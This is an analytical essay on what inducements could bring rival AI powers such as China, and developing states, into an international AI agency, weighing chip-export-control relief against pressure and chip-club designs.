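# What could bring rival AI powers and developing states into an international AI agency

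## Why states might need to be paid to join an AI agency

An international AI agency is a proposed intergovernmental body that would set rules for advanced AI, check whether states follow them, or share the technology's benefits. No existing body has the power to inspect AI development. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) traces the idea to mid-2023, when academics, companies and public figures including the Pope and the UN Secretary-General proposed a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

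The idea has since become more prominent in diplomacy. In September 2026 a candidate to lead the UN called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). A week later, Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing, coordination and capacity-building, and pressed for practical solutions. But Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, had come out against global control over AI in July, according to *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti.

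The state or group of states that founds such an agency (its sponsor) has to persuade other states to accept new obligations. Some might accept them out of fear of what unregulated AI could do. Others would probably want something in return, which negotiators call an inducement or a side payment. How large it has to be depends first on what a state would give up by joining.

### What an agency would ask of its members

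The lightest demand an agency could make of states is reporting. Companies produce an AI model through a training run, a computation that can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. Most proposals start with the runs behind frontier models, those at or near the highest capability yet reached. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* outlines a system in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large run, and the firm supplying the computing power would check the notice before granting access. This paperwork costs little, and the main drawback for states is the information they would give up. Even the location and capacity of a country's data centres could reveal other things its military would rather keep secret.

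The number of companies that have to report depends on the reporting threshold. Proposals usually set it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform during training. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed treaty thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. The threshold would also need regular revision, because better algorithms get the same result from less computation. So a state that signs now does not know exactly what it will have to report in five years.

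Common safety rules go further. Scholefield and colleagues propose that auditors examine each large model and its developer's security and risk management, and that states pause any project that government AI safety institutes judge too dangerous. A government would then give up control over a decision it may regard as its own. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a related arrangement in which limits could be loosened only with the approval of a council of experts. Finke expects governments to be less likely to join if they foresee disagreeing with the council, since a government might care more about unemployment than the council does, or be bolder or more cautious.

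Inspections have long put states off. Belfield recalls that Soviet objections to on-site visits held up arms control during the Cold War, and in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. Belfield proposes narrow visits, in which inspectors would check randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment, and little else. Other designs are more open-ended. In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), extra scrutiny would follow from computing patterns that do not match declared work, credible outside reports of a violation, a missed report or an oversized training run, so a member could not predict how often it would face such scrutiny.

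The heaviest demand is a limit on AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to sit in a monitored facility, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. The Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on its R1 model, released in January 2025, so the treaty would bar China from repeating a training run that one of its own firms has already completed.

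Limits on hardware alone would not work for long, because researchers keep finding ways to build more capable AI with less hardware. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that a laboratory could keep serving its existing models to customers, but its frontier research would stop. The drawbacks Scher and colleagues list include forgone useful capabilities, the loss of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information through verification, losses for industry and financial markets, and some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They think the danger of superintelligence justifies accepting these drawbacks.

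Verification technology is immature, which makes joining an agency more burdensome than it might one day be. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, hold that constraints on frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited. That may be right, but the less intrusive methods are the least ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that treaty proposals rely on chips that meter their own use and on checks that preserve privacy, and that neither yet works well enough for governance. Until they do, verification requires inspections inside data centres, and governments and companies dislike that exposure.

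### The nuclear bargain

Most proposals base their answer to this problem on nuclear history. In his 1953 speech "Atoms for Peace", US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed slowing the spread of nuclear weapons by promoting civilian uses of nuclear technology. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, a blog series co-written by Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, describes the resulting deal. States would accept international oversight and limits on weapons work in exchange for peaceful nuclear technology and the expertise to use it.

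The IAEA opened in 1957 with two aims. Article II of its statute commits it to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity", and to ensure, so far as it can, that its assistance serves no military purpose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 tied these aims more closely together, giving states that wanted reactors a practical reason to accept inspections. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in civilian use. Article III bars members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to such states unless safeguards apply. In return, Article IV affirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and know-how for it.

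Nuclear safeguards developed slowly. They covered only research reactors and small power reactors at first, and the model agreement for full inspections came in the early 1970s, about thirteen years after the IAEA was founded. The NPT now has 191 parties. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2025 proposal by Robinson for a new "Grand Bargain" on a faster schedule, in which the United States and China would start negotiating at once and have a first version of an AI agency by 2028.

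It is less clear how much of the nuclear success the payments explain. Finke attributes most of it to fear. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at one in three or higher, and governments with such fears accepted inspections they would otherwise have found expensive or insulting. If that is right, the more its members feared AI, the less an AI agency would need to offer them. Scher and colleagues similarly expect most states to sign once they understand the risks, with benefits and sanctions as additional incentives for reluctant states. But they also judged that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop. The UN speeches of September 2026 suggest that concern has grown since, but they do not commit any state to accepting inspections.

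The nuclear bargain is also hard to copy for AI. Power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to under 5%, while a bomb needs closer to 90%, so a supplier can provide fuel that generates electricity but can't be used in a weapon. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* finds no equivalent line in AI, where a model good at designing medicines may also be good at designing toxins. The series adds that even nuclear help sometimes sped up proliferation. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, treats the whole nuclear regime as an export cartel. A cartel works only while its members control something that nobody can get without them, and for AI the candidate is chips.

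### Why chips are the usual lever

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models, and specialised chips in data centres supply most of it. Very few companies can make these chips. Nvidia, an American firm, dominates their design. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. According to Belfield, many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 worldwide for each sensitive item in the nuclear trade.

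Chip export controls ban or require licences for the sale of advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment or remote computing to certain buyers. The United States began the current regime in October 2022, mainly to limit China's ability to buy or build high-end data-centre chips, and allies later joined it. The controls also cover chip-design software and the lithography machines that print chips. The United States and a handful of partners are therefore almost the only states that can offer control relief, which means loosening these rules in return for a commitment.

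Compute suits this role because it can be measured and withheld. A chip performs a known number of operations per second and a large cluster draws a visible amount of electricity, so a regulator can add these up and compare the total with a threshold. Access to compute can be denied, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm can pass it on for free. Belfield observes that a state cannot escape dependence by stockpiling chips, because the stockpile falls behind the newest generation within a few years or even months.

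Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement based on these facts and modelled on Article III of the NPT. Chip-producing states would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that an AI agency had found compliant with its safeguards. Diplomats call this issue linkage, because agreement on one matter (inspections) depends on a concession in another (trade). Some evidence supports the approach. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that found treaties more effective when they concerned trade or finance and included enforcement, and they rate trade and the sharing of benefits as the most promising incentives for an AI treaty.

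AI Frontiers disputes that chips are scarce enough to serve as an inducement. The commentary cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, expects Chinese firms to catch up eventually, and notes that freely downloadable models may be good enough for most business and military purposes. Belfield, writing nine months earlier, thought smuggling was relatively small and a Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away. They disagree largely about how long chips will remain useful for bargaining. On either account, an offer of chips is worth more to a buyer now than it will be once that buyer can make its own, so a sponsor that plans to trade chips away has some reason to do so soon.

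### A test for joining

The choice facing a government can be put as a simple inequality. A state joins if

V + pT − C ≥ O

where V is the value of the regime to that state, for instance the safety it gains when others accept limits. T is the inducement and p is the chance, as the state itself judges it, that the sponsor will deliver. C is the cost of compliance and exposure. O is the outside option, which is whatever the state gets by refusing, including a competing offer from someone else.

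The numbers in both illustrations below are invented and the units are arbitrary.

Suppose a rival of the sponsor can build frontier AI. It values the regime at 4 and puts the burden of limits and inspections at 8. The sponsor promises relief worth 6. Refusing would leave the race as it was, so the value of staying out, O, is 0. If the rival thinks the sponsor is 50% likely to keep its promise (p = 0.5), joining is worth 4 + 3 − 8 = −1, so it refuses. At p = 0.8, joining is worth 4 + 4.8 − 8 = 0.8, so it joins. The rival joins whenever p is above 2/3.

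*Illustration 2: a developing state.* A low- or middle-income state mostly uses AI from elsewhere and has little compute of its own. The regime is worth 1 to it, compliance costs 1, the sponsor offers 2, and the outside option is worth 1.5. At p = 0.5, joining brings 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, less than the outside option, so the state refuses. It joins once p reaches 0.75, where joining is also worth 1.5.

The developing state needs a much smaller payment than the rival, but it must be more confident of receiving it because it has an outside option. If a competing offer raised the value of that option from 1.5 to 2, the state would join only if delivery were certain. A sponsor that nobody trusts can compensate by promising more, but this gets expensive. If the chance of delivery were 50%, the payment promised to the rival would have to rise from 6 to 8, and the payment promised to the developing state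 from 2 to 3.

A sponsor can also change the other terms. Narrow inspections lower C, and so does a right to withdraw. Finke recommends letting members leave in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, which is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so that no member has to stand by while an outsider overtakes it. Threats change O. Scher and colleagues would deny AI chips to states that stay outside. For a country that buys those chips freely today, this makes refusal worse without making membership any better, but for a country without access to them, getting chips would be a reward for joining.

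The sponsor must also value the other state's membership more than the payment plus the added risk, such as strengthening a competitor or putting a dangerous capability in the wrong hands. The burden on the sponsor can be quite different from the payment's value to the recipient. Lifting a chip ban costs a treasury nothing, and chipmakers would welcome the sales, so nearly all of the sponsor's burden is risk. For a data centre in a poor country, the burden is mostly financial. Terms that reassure the recipient can also expose the sponsor. Delivering the chips before the inspectors arrive would make payment certain (p = 1), but would leave the sponsor with nothing to withhold if the inspectors never got in.

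### Why the two audiences differ

A capable rival that refuses to join can make everyone else's limits on AI nearly pointless. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and Finke puts the American lead in 2026 at around seven months. A sponsor therefore has reason to pay a great deal for a rival's membership, but for the same reason the rival cannot benefit from the regime without joining it.

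Belfield nevertheless thought an agency of American allies without China was more likely, given general antagonism, Chinese resentment of the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency could set standards and certify data centres, but it is hard to see how it could assure its members that a halt would hold.

A developing state has no frontier training runs to give up, so complying would require little of it. But if the large powers restrain themselves, it is safer whether or not it signs, so that safety gives it no reason to join. Competing offers, including any from the China-led organisation founded in 2026, also make staying out more attractive. The regime's success will not depend on whether any one developing state signs.

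Together, though, these states have things a sponsor needs, including the legitimacy their membership would bring. Critics have long attacked the NPT for allowing some states a dangerous capability while denying it to others, and Belfield expects the same complaint about chips. Some developing states have land and power for data centres, and some have minerals that electronics manufacturers need, such as the cobalt and tantalum of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. These states can also help stop developers from avoiding the rules by moving abroad. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers could dodge some checks by renting data centres in another jurisdiction, and Belfield worries about a "compute haven" that would attract AI developers as a tax haven attracts money. Only the few states with enough electricity and capital to host a large cluster matter for this purpose. Some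 of the most likely hosts, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, are rich importers of chips that don't fit well as either rival AI powers or developing states.

Whether China or the United States is the rival to be recruited depends on which of them sponsors the agency. The country ahead in AI may well be the harder one to recruit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models entry into an AI treaty as a game between two unequal players. It finds that the leader will stay out if it is confident enough of winning, values the win highly enough and thinks catastrophe unlikely enough. Given plausible values for the other two factors, joining can still be in the leader's interest even at an 80% chance of winning. Where it is not, the paper suggests that the laggard could offer concessions to bring the leader in. If China were the sponsor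 and behind in AI, it could not offer American chips and would have to find something else that the United States wanted.

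## The case for trading chip-control relief for commitments from China

When the United States is the sponsor trying to bring in China, the obvious thing to offer is chips. Sebastian Mallaby, a financial journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, backed the chip controls in 2023, when it seemed plausible that they would keep frontier AI from China. In 2026, after eight days of meetings in China, he wrote in the *New York Times* that the controls had failed and that Washington should seek an AI safety agreement with Beijing like the nuclear agreements it once made with Moscow.

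### Mallaby's proposal

Mallaby thinks a powerful AI model could be dangerous in the hands of the Chinese government, or of criminals and terrorists. The Biden administration designed its policy around the Chinese government. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a podcast debate with Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, Mallaby argues that trying to keep AI from China makes China unlikely to help the United States keep it from terrorists.

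Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are the main worry. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall a model once it has been downloaded. When hackers used Claude and ChatGPT in a large cyberattack in Mexico, Anthropic and OpenAI cut off the hackers' access, which no company could have done with a downloaded model. The best open-weight models come from China, so an American ban on open-weight models would achieve little by itself.

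Mallaby sketched the agreement in an interview with The Wire China in May 2026. Both governments would review models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and neither would allow powerful ones to be released with open weights. Other countries would have to accept the agreement, because none of them can build advanced AI without American or Chinese technology. They would get AI on condition that they followed these rules, just as states without nuclear weapons got reactors with conditions attached.

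Mallaby would not give up the chip controls unilaterally and thinks talks could start with them in place. But if a deal required "the sweetener of removing or loosening the chip controls", Mallaby would consider the trade, because the controls slow China only a little. Mallaby estimated that Chinese laboratories were then six months behind.

Mallaby admits that the evidence that China would be interested is thin. It comes from about 30 conversations in which academics and company leaders raised AI safety without prompting. Mallaby's translator warned that the Communist Party had little interest in anything except acceleration. But one Chinese chief executive said the company might not be able to keep its models open-weight for much longer. Mallaby expects Beijing to restrict the most dangerous models at home to protect its own stability, but fears it might still let companies release them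 abroad. An agreement would therefore have to cover exports too.

Other supporters of this trade give different reasons. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, argues that publicly blaming Chinese progress on theft and loopholes makes technical safety talks harder, according to Domino Theory. An article in The Diplomat in May 2024 suggested that China could receive advanced hardware in return for showing a credible commitment to safety, and use much of it to test models. It would be difficult to ensure that China used the chips for testing, because the same chips can also train new models.

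### What Beijing has asked for

Chinese officials raised the chip controls at the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China's delegation included its science and industry ministries as well as foreign-policy officials, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). American critics leave out those two ministries when they say that the United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks while China sent foreign-policy officials who wanted the controls lifted.

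Still, the public summaries suggest that the two sides had different concerns. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, report that the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI while Beijing protested at American "restrictions and pressure". According to the South China Morning Post (2024), a US official had ruled out bargaining over technology protection before the meeting, so a trade was never on offer.

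The Geneva talks had one result, an agreement later in 2024 on human control over nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* attributes the agreement to them. The Biden administration was still tightening the chip controls at the time, so China made at least one narrow commitment without getting relief from them.

Beijing's requests have since become more specific. In August 2025 it was reportedly pressing for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2025). In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI. On 1 June a commentary in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, welcomed cooperation but objected to chip controls, curbs on cloud computing and limits on investment (Tian, *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist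 Party mouthpiece says*, 2026). The consultancy Trivium China read the commentary as setting terms for the safety talks (*US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions*, 2026).

China and the US held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, during their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That makes it easier to link AI and trade issues, since the officials who discuss AI risk now work alongside those who discuss tariffs. In October, after Washington told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, China's commerce ministry asked Washington to revoke its restrictions on Chinese AI companies and make good use of the dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

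On 16 November the US Commerce Department instead extended the controls to overseas data centres that serve Chinese firms. The Chinese ministry called for consultation and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Trump and Xi were friendly when they met in Shenzhen three days later, but the chip dispute remained unresolved, Ng writes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

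None of these statements mentions anything that China would do about AI in return. Beijing describes the controls as a wrong that Washington should correct, so it may resent having to make concessions to get them removed. Chinese academics have come closer to proposing terms. AI Safety in China quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who wants reciprocal exchanges on a short list of serious risks and rejects compliance rules that the United States writes alone.

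### What relief could consist of

The smallest concession would be licences for older or deliberately weakened chips, such as the H20, which Nvidia designed for China. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* explains that Nvidia cut the chip's computing power to satisfy the export rules but gave it strong memory. As a result, the H20 is poor at training large models and good at running finished ones. Chips like this would help China use AI across its factories and logistics. Washington can stop further sales by refusing the next licence, as it did in April 2025 before reversing itself in July, but it can't recall chips that have already been exported.

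Licences for newer chips would be worth much more. Washington has allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200, but as of May 2026 it had not agreed to sell the more advanced B30A. McGuire estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce at most 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's best chip is about five times worse than Nvidia's, and under Huawei's own plans the gap will grow to 17 times within two years. McGuire thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough compute for a frontier training run. He uses these figures to argue for keeping the controls, but they also show how valuable relief could be to China. The drawback is that a later ban would take a few years to have much effect, because China would keep using the chips it had bought.

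Remote rental could give Chinese companies the same computing power without handing over any hardware. A company in Hangzhou can train a model on chips in Malaysia, and the data centre's owner can cut it off at once. When McGuire and Mallaby recorded their debate, American law did not stop Chinese firms from training on American clouds. The November rule now covers data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Sputnik's *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026) reports that those supplying large amounts of compute to firms based in China have 90 days to obtain a US licence, and that officials will review applications case by case. Washington could therefore offer relief by approving applications. But cutting access works only if the owner knows who the customer is, and Mallaby points out that Chinese developers can hide behind front companies. China would also keep any model it had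 finished training.

Chipmaking equipment would be the largest concession. Five companies make most of the advanced machines: ASML, Japan's Tokyo Electron, and the American firms Applied Materials, KLA and Lam. With their machines, China could produce far more of its own chips and would then have little need for American ones. The suppliers could later withhold spare parts and servicing, but China would keep the machines. Rhodium Group calls the equipment controls "foundational", meaning they exist to hold back Chinese chip production, and distinguishes them from "transactional" controls that Washington imposes to bargain. In 2025 Washington restricted chip-design software and soon lifted the restriction as part of a trade truce. Kevin Xu, a technology investor quoted by Advisor Perspectives (2025), thought even equipment could be part of a "tech grand bargain". But a sponsor that sold it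 would give up much of its power to enforce the commitments it got in exchange.

### How a deal could be staged

Mallaby's interview leaves the timetable open, but existing policies and proposals contain most of what a staged deal would need. China Books Review's *Before parity* recommends tying deeper US engagement to measurable changes in China's behaviour in cyberspace, and strengthening hardware safeguards. Rhodium Group notes that Washington could loosen or tighten chip licensing to put pressure on Beijing. A chips-for-safety deal could combine these ideas by easing controls in stages, each after China takes a step that the US can verify.

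It would make sense to begin with rented compute, because that is the easiest relief to withdraw. If China introduced reviews before release and stopped its companies from publishing open-weight models above an agreed level of capability, the United States could issue six-month licences for overseas data centres to serve named Chinese firms. Compliance on open weights would be unusually easy to monitor because the releases are public, though the two sides would still have to agree on how to test whether a model was over the limit. After a year of exchanging test results and incident reports, the United States could license a fixed batch of older chips for declared data centres. Newer chips would follow in small batches once inspectors could check training runs, and the deal would exclude chipmaking equipment.

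Location checks would help with the batches. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress in spring 2026 that would make companies verify that AI chips stay where they are licensed to be. According to Rhodium Group, companies could do this with tracking built into the chip or with regular on-site audits. The same checks could show whether a chip sold to a commercial data centre in China had gone to a military laboratory. They would not show what the chip was computing, so a limit on training would need other forms of verification.

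The last part is snapback, a clause that restores the restrictions automatically after a violation. Someone has to decide whether a violation has happened. If Washington decides alone, Beijing will think Washington can revoke the relief at will, and if both must agree, Beijing can block the finding. An AI agency with its own technical staff could make that decision, which is one reason to put the deal inside one.

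Snapback also leaves China with any chips that arrived before the violation was detected. If the United States shipped 10,000 chips a month (an invented figure) and needed five months to detect and confirm a breach, China would keep the 50,000 chips shipped in the meantime. Smaller batches or quicker detection would reduce that number. If China rented compute instead, the supply would stop the day the breach was confirmed. But no clause can recall an open-weight model after its release, so snapback can only deter violations of the commitment Mallaby cares about most.

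China could reimpose export controls of its own if Washington took the commitments and withheld the chips. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths and magnets, which threatened production lines around the world, and Rhodium Group sees that pressure as one cause of the American reversal on the H20.

### Why supporters prefer relief to money

China has money to spend on AI, but chip controls limit the computing power it can buy, so offering it cash would not solve the shortage. McGuire says that Chinese AI companies and national leaders all complain of too little computing power, and expects that without the controls they would build some of the largest data centres in the world, with heavy state subsidies.

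Relief can even earn the sponsor money. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue, according to Fortune (2025), and it later put a 25% charge on the H200. At 25%, $10 billion of sales would bring the US Treasury $2.5 billion. But if Nvidia passes the charge on to its customers, the relief is worth less to China and so is a weaker inducement. A government that comes to rely on the income also has a reason to overlook violations. And while supply is short, selling chips to China leaves fewer for American AI companies, which McGuire notes can't get enough of them either.

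Critics usually object that this trade rewards a competitor. Mallaby replies that the controls protect only a small lead, and that a law firm or an army takes longer to put AI to work than the three to six months by which China trails. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two or three months in 2026, down from 12 to 14, even though Washington was tightening the controls for much of that time. A commentary in Fortune (2026) rejects the idea of a race that one side wins at the other's expense.

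The strength of this case depends on how fast AI is about to improve. Mallaby concedes that the leading laboratories already use AI to write much of the code for its successors, but expects slow deployment to keep any one country from getting far ahead. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* states the condition in its title. Anyone who expects AI to take over most AI research soon will highly value even a few months' lead.

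If the reply is right that the controls barely hold China back, lifting them is worth little to China, and a sponsor can't get much in return for it. Relaxing controls on chips that mainly run finished models may still help Beijing more than it hurts Washington, because these chips would bring Chinese industry large commercial gains while adding less to its ability to train frontier models. Mallaby calls the controls "an act of aggression" that disrupted some of China's most important companies, so lifting them may also bring a political gain by removing a grievance.

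Mallaby's strongest point is that without a deal, Chinese companies would go on publishing powerful models for anyone to download. Within a year or so, criminals could have an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of that skill. The United States would keep its lead of a few months over China, but being six months ahead would do little to stop those criminals.

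## The case for keeping chip controls and reserving benefits for members

Most opponents of Mallaby's trade agree that Washington and Beijing should talk about dangerous models, but they don't think Washington should offer chips in exchange. The day before the two presidents met in Beijing in May, Singer (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the United States should reject any "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024. Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, also thinks a grand bargain to calm the whole AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable.

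Singer doesn't spell out what is wrong with the trade, but the rest of the article suggests that it may be unnecessary. China has begun to take extreme risks seriously for its own reasons. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for them, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to his company's. Singer proposes that the two governments compare testing methods, including how to organise red teams, which deliberately try to make models misbehave. If both sides want this anyway, neither has to offer the other anything in return. But comparing methods requires very little of either government, far less than an agency that inspected data centres or capped training runs would.

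### Pressure instead of payment

McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, doubts that Beijing would keep a serious promise even if Washington gave it something in return. McGuire argues that the Chinese government worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists with AI, and sees safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. It is also deeply suspicious of arms control, which Chinese military strategists have described as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages. These strategists believe that concessions to Washington weakened the Soviet Union. China agreed in 2024 to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, but McGuire thinks neither country would give up the advantages of AI in any other military field.

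McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's mind. Washington could loosen the controls, let China catch up and hope that it kept its word. It could wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements on crisis communication and nuclear testing within a year of that crisis. Or Washington could apply "maximum pressure" by closing every loophole in the chip controls, while keeping a dialogue open only on safety. McGuire prefers pressure because the other two options would make American security depend on either Chinese goodwill or a disaster.

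The argument for pressure is that a wider gap would give China more reason to want an agreement. McGuire put China eight months behind in spring 2026 and thought tighter controls could stretch that to 18 or 24 months, since China would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power that year as American firms. A government that far behind would see American AI as a threat, so it would gain from an agreement that limited American AI even modestly. It would also expect the United States, with its better models, to catch and punish violations.

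In the earlier inequality, pressure raises V, the regime's value to China, while Mallaby's trade adds a payment. The rival in the invented example valued the regime at 4 and put its burden at 8, so without a payment it would join only if V doubled.

McGuire says little about why the United States would sign. An agreement would give China a limit on American AI, and a government with a two-year lead has less reason to accept that limit than one with an eight-month lead. The Cold War is also awkward evidence that pressure produces agreements. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union throughout the 1950s, yet by McGuire's own account the talks achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which looks more like a case for waiting for a scare. While the gap widened, Chinese companies could keep publishing open-weight models, though with less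 compute they would presumably reach each level of capability later.

Other critics of easing chip controls object to the precedent it sets. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip nearly six times as powerful as the H20. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) warned that the concession would damage future negotiations, and called instead for more investigators and more sales to allies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) adds that the conditions on H200 licences are hard to audit once the chips are in China.

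CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* goes further, saying that export controls historically "were never treated as bargaining chips", which isn't quite right. Lind and Mastanduno's study of Cold War technology controls, *Hard Then, Harder Now*, describes State Department officials who wanted to ease controls to win Soviet agreement on arms control. The precedent is discouraging, though, because using the controls this way exasperated allies and companies, who couldn't plan around rules that Washington kept switching on and off.

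### Three designs for a club

A sponsor that refuses to trade its chips for promises can still reserve them for states that accept its rules. This lowers O, what a state gets by staying out. The rival in the example would join without any payment if staying out left it 4 units worse off than it is now.

The Biden administration designed something similar in its last days. Its AI diffusion rule sorted countries into three groups for access to advanced chips (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Close allies faced almost no restrictions, countries under American arms embargoes (including China) faced the tightest ones, and all other countries fell in between. A country's group depended mostly on its relations with Washington, so regulating AI well would have done little to move it to a less restricted group. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025.

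Three proposals would make access depend more on what a state does about AI. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) would build a club around the United States and its democratic allies, which together contribute more than 90% of the value of the AI chip supply chain. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would make compliance with an AI agency's safeguards a condition of buying chips in bulk. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that certifies how well each country regulates AI. Its members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries.

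| | Who can join | What members receive | What outsiders lose | What it offers China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Most states that accept the rules | Chips, frontier models and a share of AI's benefits | Advanced chips, large-scale cloud computing and high-risk models | Perhaps membership; whether only democracies can join is left open |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Any state that complies with the agency's safeguards | The right to buy advanced chips in bulk | Bulk purchases of advanced chips | A way out of the present ban, if inspectors can confirm compliance |
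| Jurisdictional certification (Trager and colleagues) | Any state whose AI regulation meets the standards | Trade in AI products and inputs, and help with regulation | Markets for their AI products, and possibly chips | Access to markets and probably a board seat, but no guarantee of chips |

Under O'Keefe's proposal, members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and keep dangerous systems away from non-members. The benefits would compensate members for accepting the rules, and the controls would stop outsiders from undercutting them. A central body would write the standards and send inspectors, and members would also review one another. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. But expulsion is a weak threat if the state can keep what it has already received. O'Keefe worries that a member could defect and keep its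 chips and model weights, and therefore prefers benefits that a member would lose if it defected.

Belfield's plan builds on existing export controls in four steps. Producers would first give every advanced chip an ID and record its owners in a registry, which could begin with reports from only six companies. Auditors would then make random checks, and the last recorded holder of a missing chip would be held responsible. Next, producers would build in security hardware, such as a feature that helps confirm a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal. They would stop supplying chips to states outside the agency only in the last step. The earlier steps would help enforce today's controls even without an agency, so governments could take them before deciding whether they want one.

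Trager and colleagues rely more on import bans than on export controls. If most large markets banned AI products from uncertified countries, any country hoping to export them would need a certificate. Shipping already works somewhat like this, because ports can refuse or detain ships from states that fail international maritime standards. Finance offers some evidence that such pressure changes laws. The Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak rules against money laundering, and the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Trager and colleagues admit that the task force's effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure.

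Trade bans usually suffer from free riding, since each country would rather leave it to others to punish a violator. Trager and colleagues would therefore make upholding the ban a condition of certification, so that a member that kept trading with outsiders could lose its own certificate. But if one or two big markets left, others could follow one after another. The ban would also be difficult to enforce at the border, because a customs officer can't easily tell whether a manufacturer used an uncertified model to design a product, especially a model that anyone can download.

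China already can't buy the best chips, so a chip club could change Beijing's decision only by closing the remaining loopholes or offering China a way to join, as Belfield's agreement does. That offer would also trade chips for safety, but an agency would judge whether China had earned the chips. McGuire's objection to letting China catch up would still apply.

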